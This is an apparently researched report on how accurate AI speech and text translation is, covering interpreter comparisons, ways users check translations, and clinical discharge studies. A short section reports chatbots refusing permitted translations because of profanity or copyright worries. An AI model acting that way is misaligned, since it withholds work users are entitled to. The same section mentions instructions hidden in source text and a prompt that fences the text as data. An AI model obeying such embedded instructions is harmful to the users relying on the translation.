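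Other companies can build live translation into their own services. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduces a model that costs $0.034 a minute, or about $2 an hour. It translates speech from more than 70 languages but into only 13. If a guest speaks a language outside those 13, a hotel could use the model to understand them but not to reply in their language.

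Independent tests of these products are scarce. In *We tested Apple's Live Translation feature*, the British consumer organisation Which? had four bilingual people chat in Italian, Spanish, German and French while testers listened through AirPods Pro 3. The translations were generally accurate, and the testers could follow the meaning despite mistakes. The app turned "British Airways" into "Briti shareway", an obvious error. When a German speaker said that her sister had to work, the app produced "This time I have to work her".

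Timing caused as much trouble as wording. The Spanish translation slowed down with background noise, and long pauses made the conversation feel unnatural. Testers found it distracting to hear the speaker and the translation together. They relied partly on the speaker's body language and partly on the app's text, which was faster than its voice in the French test. When a speaker paused for breath, the app treated the next words as a new sentence. Which? tested only four people, with noise in half the tests, so it couldn't separate the effect of noise from the effect of the language or speaker.

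### Accents and everyday requests

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can understand spoken requests after AI translation. The 174 English speakers in the study were white Americans, Black Americans or people whose first language was Hindi. Each person read out requests of 40 to 60 words for situations such as booking a taxi, checking into a hotel or asking a pharmacist about medicine. One of four systems translated each recording into Portuguese. A Portuguese speaker then answered up to ten questions about the translation, and a bilingual person checked the answers and scored the translation out of 100. The original speaker saw these results and rated the translation from 1 to 5 on satisfaction, trust and willingness to use it in real life.

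Only about half of the 1,738 translations averaged 4 or more, the level that Attanasio and colleagues treat as usable. The share varied by group:

| Speakers | Usable translations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans | over 66% | 3.87 |
| Black Americans | 49% | 3.48 |
| Hindi speakers | 43% | 3.35 |

Bilingual checkers also scored translation quality higher for white Americans than for Hindi speakers, by 13.7 points after adjusting for the system and the type of request. The evidence for a gap in usability is less clear. The overall differences between language groups were no longer statistically significant once the researchers also adjusted for how favourably people had rated the translations before seeing the results, but the gap between white American women (4.18) and Hindi-speaking women (3.69) was still significant.

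The choice of system mattered most. A cascade and one of the three recent direct models did best, and the other two direct models did worse. All four were openly available, and commercial apps may do better. But participants read fluent scripts in quiet surroundings, which probably made the task easier than a real conversation.

Speakers cared most about whether the details got through. Someone asking for directions, for example, needs the right street name more than a smooth sentence. The share of questions that the listener answered correctly correlated at 0.63 with the speaker's rating, compared with 0.56 for the bilingual checker's overall score and 0.42 to 0.49 for automatic metrics. A rating of 4 corresponded to about 91% correct answers.

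### How people repair a misunderstanding

The listeners in this experiment couldn't ask the speaker anything. Attanasio and colleagues believe theirs is the first study to approximate realistic communication through speech translation, so there is little direct evidence on how travellers, migrants or service staff sort out misunderstandings with current apps. Grab, a ride-hailing company whose users make more than 10 million voice calls a month, is testing Google's model for calls between drivers and passengers at pickups. Google's announcement gives no results from the trial.

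The experiment does show why a reply is useful. Before learning how the listener had done, speakers in all three groups rated the translations too favourably. When they found out, their ratings fell by 0.19 points among white Americans, 0.20 among Black Americans and 0.40 among Hindi speakers. In a real conversation, a puzzled look or an odd answer gives the speaker some of the same information.

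In Lisbon, the passer-by might reply that there is no Rua da Praia nearby. The traveller can then repeat the name more slowly, type it or show it on a map. Rephrasing helps because it gives the software a different sentence to translate, and "the street in the centre, near the river" provides more context than the name alone. Pointing avoids the software, and a gesture can easily confirm a direction such as "second left".

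Asking the other person to repeat a detail works much better than asking whether they understood. The passer-by may honestly answer "yes" after hearing 50 instead of 15. If they say the number back through the app, the traveller will probably hear "fifty" and notice. The mistake gets through only if a second error happens to turn 50 back into 15. Suppose, for illustration, that the app gets a number wrong 5% of the time in each direction and that one return error in ten restores the original number. The chance of an unnoticed mistake is then:

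0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

That is one in 4,000, compared with one in 20 without the check. The check will occasionally cause a false alarm, when the app conveys the number correctly but garbles the reply. The one-in-4,000 figure applies only if errors in the two directions are independent and the traveller notices every mismatch.

Casual conversation can tolerate a high error rate mainly because of repair, which makes errors less likely to go unnoticed. In small talk, the remaining errors usually do little harm. But repair depends on people being willing to interrupt, which is harder with an impatient clerk or a boss. It is also harder on a phone call, where they can't point to things. They also need some reason to suspect a problem. If the app turns "take the number 15 bus" into "take the number 50 bus", the instruction still sounds sensible, and the traveller may not notice the mistake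 until they get off in the wrong place.

### Comparisons with interpreters

Ding made one of the most detailed comparisons. In February 2026, five products (from Tencent, Microsoft, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao) translated a prepared speech by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and a live interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Fourteen professional interpreters and 12 advanced students interpreted the same recordings from English into Chinese. Two experienced interpreters marked the errors according to how they would affect a listener. A major error counted as 1 point and a minor error as 0.2, which is the same ratio as in MQM but on a different scale.

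The table shows each product's score on the two halves of each recording and, in brackets, how many of the 26 human interpreters it beat. Ding assigned the letters at random.

| Product | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
| C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
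| D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

The best product beat most of the interpreters on the speech but few of them on the interview, where the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1. Everyday conversation is closer to the interview, since people hesitate, interrupt and leave sentences unfinished. But this contrast comes from only two recordings, which differed in speed as well as preparation. The interview ran at about 170 words a minute, compared with 140 for the speech.

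Other details of the test favoured either the interpreters or the products. Interpreters had a live transcript to help them in half of the human interpretations, but the contrast between speech and interview also held for those without one. Ding scored the products on the final text on the screen, so earlier versions that they had since rewritten did not affect their scores. A person following live would have had to cope with those changes.

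The causes of the errors also changed. Speech recognition caused four of product B's five major errors in the second half of the speech, but only two of 11 in the first half of the interview. Better microphones and recognisers would therefore help the strongest products less in conversation than one might expect from the chain of programs. In the weaker products, D and A, recognition still caused most of the major errors.

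*Comparing Machine and Human Simultaneous Interpreting*, which Pan and Seeber presented at WMT in 2026, tested four machine systems against professional interpreters in five target languages. According to Ding, the machines typically covered more of the source than the professionals did, but Pan and Seeber warn that their measure can count deliberate condensing as omission. Experts rated only the human versions, while the machines were scored automatically. The test used a re-enacted conference roundtable with prepared speech, so it can't show how the machines would handle a casual conversation.

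*Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for human interpreters. The study compared them with two leading commercial services, translating between Polish and English at a realistic event staged at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. Professionals did better than final-year students, who did better than the machines.

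Some comparisons that seem to favour machines give them an easier task. Ding describes a comparison by Ioannidis in which a human interpreter made 49 errors translating speeches from English to Greek and an AI system made 28. The AI system worked from a written transcript, while the interpreter had to listen and speak at the same time.

### What interpreters still do better

Interpreters are better at deciding what to leave out. In the first half of the interview, Ding counted an average of 12.8 major errors of meaning per product and 4.0 per human interpreter, but the interpreters made more major omissions (3.1 compared with 0.8). A listener may ask about a missing detail, while a wrong one usually sounds complete. Leaving out the right things takes skill, though, and weaker interpreters lose important content too. In the second half of the speech, the eight best performers averaged 1.5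 major omissions and the eight worst averaged 9.0.

Human interpreters are also clearly better at managing turns when several people share a language. None of the five products in Ding's test distinguished between the speakers. When the guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all", one product merged the two into thanks for not having the guest attend in person. This problem should be rarer between two people who speak different languages, because the change of language shows who is talking, but a family conversation around a dinner table is more difficult to translate.

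Interpreters also handle hesitation and self-correction better. Most products in Ding's test repeated fillers and false starts in Chinese, though one largely avoided this during the interview, so the problem is probably fixable. In the Warsaw experiment, one speaker corrected themselves mid-sentence. Ding reports that the professionals edited their versions as they spoke, while the machines' output became incoherent or left out much of the content.

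There is less evidence on tone and politeness. Ding rated how correct, natural and appropriate the Chinese was, and professionals had higher average scores than any product on both recordings. In the interview, no product scored higher than any human, although one tied with seven of them on the first half. But the ratings didn't cover voice or delivery. Google claims that its model preserves a speaker's intonation, but a polite tone of voice doesn't help if the words are too informal for a stranger.

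The ability to ask for clarification may be an interpreter's biggest advantage in conversation, but Ding's experiment couldn't test it because the interpreters worked from recordings and had nobody to ask. Research has concentrated on more formal settings. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) covers conference-style interpreting and mostly leaves out dialogue. An interpreter beside the traveller in Lisbon could ask "15 or 50?" before translating the question. Software could do the same if built to, but a continuous translator that stops to ask would fall further behind the speaker.

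## Why users miss translation errors, and what helps them notice

Most people who need a translation know only one of the two languages, so they tend to judge it by whether it reads well. This worked better with older software, whose mistakes often came with clumsy wording. Language models can write fluent translations that are wrong, so fluency is now weak evidence of accuracy.

A reader can check a translation against the situation, such as the shop's locked door or the price on the bill, while a sender may never find out how the other person understood the message. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, call the reader's case inbound translation and the sender's case outbound translation. They point out that someone who knowingly reads machine translation is responsible for interpreting it with care, while someone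 who sends it is responsible for making sure the recipient will understand it correctly.

### What readers notice

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each saw four short Spanish messages, with English translations, in which a fictional visitor retraced her steps to find a lost item. Participants judged each translation, chose which of two photos showed the place, and rated their confidence in the choice. Only the second and third translations contained errors.

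Each group saw a different type of error. One saw awkward wording that didn't affect the choice of photo, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one. Another saw harmless errors of meaning, and the third saw errors that suggested the wrong photo. For example, in one Spanish message, a visitor described stepping on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a photo of a decorated floor. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which suggested a photo of a wall of sticky notes.

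Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed all three types of error, but those with some Spanish noticed only the awkward wording. Those with no Spanish didn't rate any of the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones, not even the awkwardly worded ones, which English speakers had recognised as awkward when the researchers tested the materials. Only 63 participants had no Spanish, which may have been too few to detect a modest effect.

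In the statistical model, the misleading errors cut the odds of choosing the right photo to roughly a ninth. The effect varied with knowledge of Spanish and wasn't statistically significant for people who knew it well. At that rate, someone who chose correctly nine times out of ten with good translations would be right about half the time, the same as guessing.

Participants were about as confident when the translation was wrong as when it was correct. But those who knew less Spanish were less confident in both cases, so too much trust in the software doesn't seem to explain why they relied on it. They had no good way to check the translation and nothing else to rely on. People who saw misleading errors tried more often to compare the English with the Spanish, but this didn't help those who couldn't read Spanish.

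People can also draw the wrong lesson from experience. Participants learned after each choice whether it was right, and at the end they rated their willingness to use the tool again from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 after awkward wording, 2.90 after misleading errors and 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. The differences are small, but harmless awkward wording put people off at least as much as errors that sent them to the wrong place.

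People's own tests of a translator can mislead them too. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) examines comments on the translation feature built into Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app. Many users tried it on coded or playful text whose meaning they already knew, so they could check the result. They can't do that with an ordinary post in a foreign language, and according to the study, they may accept those translations by default.

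### What senders approve

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested 72 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Participants read 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check it first. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe. Nine of the other ten contained critical errors that the researchers had inserted, mostly changed or missing phrases.

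Without help, participants approved 49% of the bad translations, compared with 73% of the good ones. They were picking up some clues, perhaps from numbers and from words that look alike in the two languages.

Each participant then judged the same sentences again with one of four aids:

| Aid | Correct before | Correct with aid | Good translations approved | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
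| Highlighted errors | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Explanation by an AI model | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Questions answered from both versions | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

The group that used the questions had the best final results, but it had also done best without help. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the back-translation group, and the two groups' final scores didn't differ significantly. With only about 18 people per aid, the experiment was too small to show which of the two is better.

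Even with the questions, which were the best aid, participants approved 31% of the bad translations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain a serious error and people behave as they did in the experiment. Without help, they would send about 25 bad messages and hold back 254 good ones. With the questions, they would send about 16 bad messages and hold back 144 good ones. The questions would therefore stop about 9 more bad messages and avoid 110 unnecessary checks. In real life, people may be less suspicious than participants who have just been told to judge translations.

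### Translating back into the original language

Back-translation is the check most users can do themselves. They have software translate the Spanish message back into English, then compare the result with what they wrote. If "don't" has disappeared or Tuesday has become Thursday, they should see the difference.

The return trip can also hide an error. Suppose someone who wants to meet by the river writes:

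- Original: "Let's meet at the bank at six."
- Spanish translation: *Quedamos en el banco a las seis.*
- Back-translation: "Let's meet at the bank at six."

The two English sentences match, but the Spanish recipient will go to a financial bank, or perhaps look for a bench. Spanish has other words, such as *orilla*, for the side of a river. The error disappears in the back-translation because English uses "bank" for both meanings. Back-translation also hides errors in anything that the target language expresses and English doesn't. If software gives a woman's "I'm tired" a masculine ending in Spanish, or uses the informal "you" for her landlord, the back-translation will look fine.

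Back-translation can also add errors, making a good translation look bad. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, found signs of both the benefit and the drawback. They gave 65 doctors who knew no Chinese a set of 28 sentences from hospital discharge notes, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions. The doctors decided which versions they would give to a patient, first without help and then with either back-translations or quality labels. The translation of instructions for taking two antibiotics contained a dangerous error. Of the doctors with back-translations, 94% correctly withheld it, compared with 53% of those with labels.

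But back-translation didn't significantly improve the doctors' overall score, which gave more weight to decisions they were confident about. Doctors who used it did worse than the other group on good translations, possibly because translating the text back introduced new errors. It also didn't expose every problem. For a sentence about which painkillers to avoid, only 31% of the doctors who used it made the right decision. The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences and used a 2023 system in both directions, so current software should produce fewer false alarms.

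Comparing two texts in one's own language is also harder than it sounds. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people an English text next to what they believed was the same text translated into Chinese and back. The researchers had actually prepared the second text in advance. Some participants saw an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT, and others saw a version in which a researcher had restored lost content.

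With simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02 points, even though the easy version had lost far more of the original. It scored 0.14 for overlap in content words, compared with 0.45 for the faithful version. The experiment used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers tested the two versions at different times. It also asked for an overall rating, and people might do better when looking for specific errors. Even so, back-translation is probably more useful for a short, plain message than for a page of dense prose.

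Senders who notice a problem may still not know how to fix it. Zouhar and colleagues had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms in Czech or Estonian, languages they couldn't read. Participants could reword their English until they were satisfied with the translation. Back-translation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers' ratings of the messages didn't improve significantly. Across all the aids tested, confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14). The translation systems predated today's language models, but the results are still a reason not to treat a reassuring back-translation as proof that the translation is good.

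Rewording a message improved some translations and made others worse. In one message, "I teach my son English" became a Czech sentence about an Englishman, and changing "English" to "English language" fixed the problem. In another, a participant replaced "my ID has expired" with "my ID is out of date", and a correct translation became an ungrammatical one about an obsolete ID.

### Quality scores

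An app could also show users the score from a quality estimation program. A number such as 0.07 means little to most people, so Mehandru and colleagues converted the scores into three labels for doctors: meaning consistent with the source, most of the meaning preserved, and significant parts missing.

The labels significantly improved the doctors' overall score, mainly by helping them accept good translations. They were much less useful for dangerous ones. Bilingual doctors had judged that nine of the 28 translations posed a moderate or greater risk to patients, but the program gave only two of these its lowest label and gave two others its best. For a translation about surgeons draining a patient's knee, only 37% of doctors with labels made the right decision, compared with 91% of those with back-translations.

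Doctors rated their confidence in the quality labels as a tool for clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for Google Translate. A label clearly rates the translation, while a garbled back-translation makes the whole system look unreliable. Newer scoring programs are better, but the label still doesn't show which part is wrong, so a user can't tell whether the problem is a missing comma or a wrong dose.

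### Highlighted words

Highlights show where a problem may be, but they usually mark words in a language the sender can't read. In the experiment by Ki and colleagues, participants who saw coloured Spanish words held back only 55% of the bad translations, compared with 51% for all participants without help. They also rated the mental effort of using this aid 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4 for the other aids.

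Marking the sender's own words avoids this problem, but the program still has to find the right words to mark. Zouhar and colleagues traced suspected errors back to the English words behind them and highlighted those words in red. Participants didn't find the highlighting useful. The program was poor at identifying wrong words, with F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.37 out of 1.

Readers can make more use of highlights because they understand the marked words. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) tested this in a game with 45 people. Participants heard French passages, read English machine translations and chose which sentences to replace with professional translations. A program then tried to answer a question from the resulting text. A correct answer earned up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each replaced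 sentence, and participants lost six points for overlooking a harmful error.

| Aid | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced whatever was marked. Highlighting may still be a good choice when an error would be serious and a second opinion is easy to get, but it is a poor one when each check means bothering a bilingual colleague. The highlights in the game were also better than an app could provide, because the program that made them had a correct English version of the speech.

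Transcripts helped mainly people with intermediate French, whose accuracy rose from 60% to 71%. Those with basic French did slightly worse with a transcript, although each of these groups had only four to six people. With practice over 16 questions, people with intermediate or fluent French learned which sentences needed replacing, while those with basic French tended to replace more sentences without choosing better. Participants learned to spot incomplete or unnatural English fairly easily, but found it much harder to learn that the system was worse at sport than at science.

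### Questions answered from both versions

Software can do some of the comparison that people find difficult. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a method in which a language model lists the facts in the original, and a second program discards any that the original doesn't support. A model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the two answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

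If a translation of "The last ferry leaves at 22:10, except on Sundays" drops the exception, someone comparing the original with its back-translation might skim past the missing words. Asking "On which day does the ferry not leave at 22:10?" makes the omission obvious, because only the original contains the answer.

The method has the same blind spot as back-translation. In the river example, "Where are we meeting?" gets the answer "at the bank" from both versions. The method can also miss details that no question covers, and it has trouble detecting changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". A whole sentence added to the translation could also go undetected, because the questions come only from the original. The answering model may hide an omission by guessing a plausible answer. To prevent this, *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025), which applies a similar method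 to paragraphs, requires the model to extract its answers from the text.

On medical translations with natural errors, the two sets of answers overlapped by an average of 0.74 in the mildest category and 0.69 for critical errors. That gap is too small for users to rely on the score alone as a warning. Users probably gain more from seeing which answers differ. In the experiment with English speakers and their Spanish-speaking neighbours, participants rated the table of questions and answers highest for trust, and those who used it changed a correct decision to a wrong one in only 8% of cases.

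### Alternative translations and questions about ambiguity

An app can also offer several translations of the same sentence. A reader who sees "bank" in one and "bench" in another knows which word to question. Comparing translations can't reveal an error they all share, and a sender who can't read them also needs back-translations.

Zouhar and colleagues tested a related aid for senders, a program that translated their English sentence into 41 languages and back to suggest other ways to phrase it. The suggestions made people more confident, but translation quality stayed the same or fell slightly. Some suggestions may have changed the meaning, and the program didn't indicate which wording would translate best.

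Asking a chatbot to flag ambiguity deals more directly with errors that back-translation hides. Before translating, a user can ask which words have more than one meaning and what the model would need to know about the people involved. For the river message, the chatbot would ideally ask which kind of bank the sender meant. None of these user studies tested this approach, so we don't know how much it helps. The model could also miss an ambiguity, or list so many unlikely ones that the user stops reading.

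The closest evidence comes from Ki and colleagues, who tested AI explanations in which Llama 3 assessed the quality of each translation in fewer than three sentences. With these explanations, participants held back 68% of the bad translations, almost as many as with the questions. But they also changed 13% of their decisions from right to wrong, the highest share for any aid, and still rated the explanations as helpful as the questions. A confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, so asking a model to point out specific ambiguities is probably safer than asking whether its translation is good.

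### When a chatbot does something other than translate

A chatbot can refuse to translate a text, comment on it, add material or reply to it. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) records several cases. Claude 3.5 declined to translate a phrase into Russian because it contained profanity. In another case, it offered a summary in German instead of a translation because the text might be under copyright. A model given a scrap of web page code to translate into Japanese replied, in Japanese, that the text was code and couldn't be translated.

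Someone who reads Japanese would recognise such an explanation at once, but a sender who doesn't might paste it into a message because it looks like the few lines of Japanese they expected. Back-translation works well here, because an apology or a comment about code looks nothing like the original.

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) found that a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to translate a few per cent of the social media posts it was given, typically because it classed them as offensive. It also failed on very short or incomplete texts, such as a lone hashtag. Refusal rates depend heavily on the model, and these figures are weak evidence about the newest ones.

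A chatbot receives the user's request and the text to be translated as one stream of words, so it may reply to the text instead of translating it. If a user pastes in "What time does the office open?", the model may produce a Spanish answer, such as "The office opens at nine", instead of a Spanish question. The recipient would then get an invented opening time. Text from a stranger can also contain instructions aimed at the chatbot. As a precaution, the translation prompt in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) has markers around the source text and an instruction to treat it strictly as text to translate. Users can do the same, although the model may not comply.

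Additions and omissions are harder to notice because the rest of the translation looks normal. Users can catch some of them without knowing the other language by checking that the paragraphs, list items, names and numbers match the original. This would reveal a missing address or an extra sentence at the end, but it would miss an error where only the word "not" was left out.

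## Medical instructions and consultations

Most clinical research on machine translation has tested the written discharge instructions that US hospitals normally give patients, which cover medicines, follow-up visits and the symptoms that should bring them back. By 2024, machine translations into Spanish were close in quality to professional ones, but those into languages such as Somali and Armenian were much worse. Fewer studies cover spoken consultations, where human interpreters did better than machines. Most of the trials tested models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the best current models probably make fewer errors.

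### Discharge instructions in four languages

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators. Both translated 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families into Spanish, Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali. Other professional translators scored both versions in 148 short sections, without knowing which version was which. An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

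The table shows the share of sections, and of whole sets of instructions, with at least one such error.

| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine and professional translations each had errors in ten of the 148 sections. The machine's errors affected eight sets of instructions and the professionals' affected four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other three languages, the machine translations were clearly worse.

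The professionals' error rates were also surprisingly high, with more than half of their Chinese instructions containing an error that another translator thought could affect care. The judges may have been strict, and the category is broad. It includes a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery that was translated as "changes in poetry", a mistake a reader would notice. In a more dangerous example, instructions to check the position of a feeding tube before each meal referred to a "test tube". A feeding tube in the wrong place can send food into a child's lungs. The published examples don't show whether the machine or a professional made each error.

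The Somali result probably reflects the hospital's system more than the current state of AI. The hospital chose a dedicated translation system partly because its informatics leaders worried that a large language model would invent content. The vendor let staff train it further on the hospital's own translated leaflets in the other three languages, but not in Somali. In the Tencent tests described earlier, GPT-6.1 Sol scored well above Microsoft Translator on low-resource languages. A model like GPT-6.1 Sol would probably do much better in Somali than the Seattle system did, but none of these clinical trials has tested one.

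### Other comparisons with professionals

Two other studies support the Spanish result. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 sets of pediatric patient instructions. Three medical translators marked the errors using a version of MQM that gives a score out of 100. The average scores differed by 1.6 points, within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance for equivalence. GPT-4o made fewer mistranslations, and the reviewers preferred its version in 52% of their ratings.

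The second study, *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), covered 53 emergency department instructions, with the doctors' spelling and grammar mistakes left in. Google Translate, GPT-4o and professional medical interpreters each translated them into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Other interpreters scored the translations from 1 to 5 and often mistook the machine translations for professional ones. The three didn't differ significantly in how often they made clinically significant errors.

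Both this study and the one in Seattle tested for non-inferiority, which means the researchers decided in advance how much worse a machine could score, then checked whether the whole plausible range of the difference stayed within that margin. The emergency department study allowed half a point. By that standard, both machines matched the professionals in all three languages on completeness, meaning and the severity of errors, but fell short on fluency in Spanish and Portuguese. Martos and colleagues set a stricter margin of 0.2 points.

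A weaker system and stricter judges are more likely explanations for the Seattle system's failure in Chinese than the stricter margin or harder texts. The system would have failed with a half-point margin too, because its average score for meaning was 0.95 points below the professionals'. There is also no sign that Seattle's texts were harder, since 27 of the 34 sets came entirely from templates.

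Results were worse for languages with less training text, even with a large language model. In a 2024 study of 20 standard instructions for children, clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole were more common with ChatGPT (33.3%) and Google Translate (23.3%) than with professional translators (8.3%), according to Medical Xpress' *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese discharge instructions* (2024). Jue (2026), an emergency doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, ran a small test of Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali translations and found nonsense and invented words.

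### Studies that compared only machines

Several other studies had no professional translations for comparison, so they can show which program did better and what kinds of errors occurred, but not whether a professional would have made fewer.

In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, GPT-4 translated about 89% accurately and Google Translate about 80%, according to the review by Kokorelias and colleagues. At most 6% of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error. The review attributes the lower Russian scores to complicated sentences and unusual wording in the English text rather than to a lack of Russian training text.

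For Chinese, that 6% ceiling is far below the 88% of sets in Seattle that had a clinically impactful error. The systems, texts and definitions of harm all differed. The Seattle figure includes errors that might only delay care, such as an unintelligible word in a list of reasons to call the doctor. A hospital that quotes either figure should also give the definition of harm behind it.

Khoong (2024), *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate*, appears to be an early report of the same research by Kong's team. It reports that Google Translate was more likely to mistranslate sentences with unusual grammar and those telling patients when to come back. The second finding is more worrying, because a patient given a wrong translation of the signs of a heart attack may stay at home. In Chinese, 94.6% of GPT's translations were accurate, compared with 89.5% of Google Translate's.

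Poor English also caused errors in an earlier study of Google Translate, by Khoong and others in 2019. According to ScienceBlog, most of the potentially harmful errors came from mistakes in the doctors' original text. An English reader could have worked out what the doctor meant. Hospitals can therefore prevent some translation errors by correcting the English first, which doesn't require knowing the other language.

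In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found that abbreviations were a particular problem for AI translation. They wrote four sets of instructions, for abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated each set into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese in September 2024. Professional medical translators scored the translations from 1 to 5.

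ChatGPT-4 had an average score of 3.79, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only significant difference within a language was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful content in two sets of instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced nothing that the translators considered harmful, but each program was tested on only 12 translations, so ChatGPT-4's true rate of harmful content could still be substantial.

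The translators' comments are more informative than the scores. Google Translate left "PCP" (primary care physician) in English, so a patient might not know which doctor to call. In the instructions on bleeding in pregnancy, it translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments". ChatGPT-4 dropped "fetal" from "fetal heart rate", so a mother could think the result was about her own heart. The reviewers also wanted some medicine names left in English, because patients would need to recognise them at an American pharmacy.

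In a small study, *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, doctors and interpreters judged Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations clinically acceptable. They flagged one case for further review because Spanish vocabulary varies by region. The study suggests telling the model which country the patient comes from.

### Professionals correcting a machine draft

Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested post-editing in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*. They compared three versions of 20 instructions from a children's hospital, which averaged 75 words, in six languages: a translation by GPT-4o alone, a GPT-4o translation corrected by a professional, and a professional translation from scratch. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the versions without knowing which was which.

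GPT-4o alone matched the professionals in Spanish and Bengali and did worst in Armenian and Somali. For overall quality in Armenian, it scored 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for professional translation and 3.9 for the corrected draft. Across all languages, reviewers preferred the corrected draft in 46.5% of cases and the professional translation in 28.4%. The corrected drafts also took less than half as long to produce on average:

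| Language | Correcting the draft (minutes) | Translating from scratch (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| All six | 7.1 | 16.8 |

GPT-4o's drafts were poor in both Armenian and Somali, but the Armenian translators spent almost three times as long correcting theirs as the Somali translators did. The corrected Armenian versions beat the professional translations on overall quality. The corrected Somali versions were still good, but less complete and fluent than the professional translations. The Somali translators may have accepted too much of the draft, or they may have had different working habits. A hospital that has translators correct AI drafts to save time should watch for unusually quick corrections in languages the software handles badly.

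At these speeds, a translator could finish about eight short instructions an hour instead of three or four. But Martos and colleagues report that hospitals usually wait several days for a written translation, and that even in exceptional cases it takes 90 to 120 minutes. If the translation work takes 17 minutes, most of the wait must come from finding a translator, sending the document and queuing. Faster editing helps a patient who is about to go home only if someone is available to do it.

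### Spoken consultations

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) found that Google Translate's voice mode made serious errors far more often than interpreters did. The researchers took 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real clinic visits, including each "um" and unfinished sentence. The passages averaged 78.5 words, or about half a minute of speech. Google Translate and qualified interpreters each translated them from English into six languages. Other professionals, who hadn't seen the original, translated the results back into English, and two researchers looked for differences. A clinician then decided which errors mattered medically, without knowing the language or whether Google Translate or an interpreter had made them.

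| Language | App: clinically wrong, of 14 | Interpreter: clinically wrong, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
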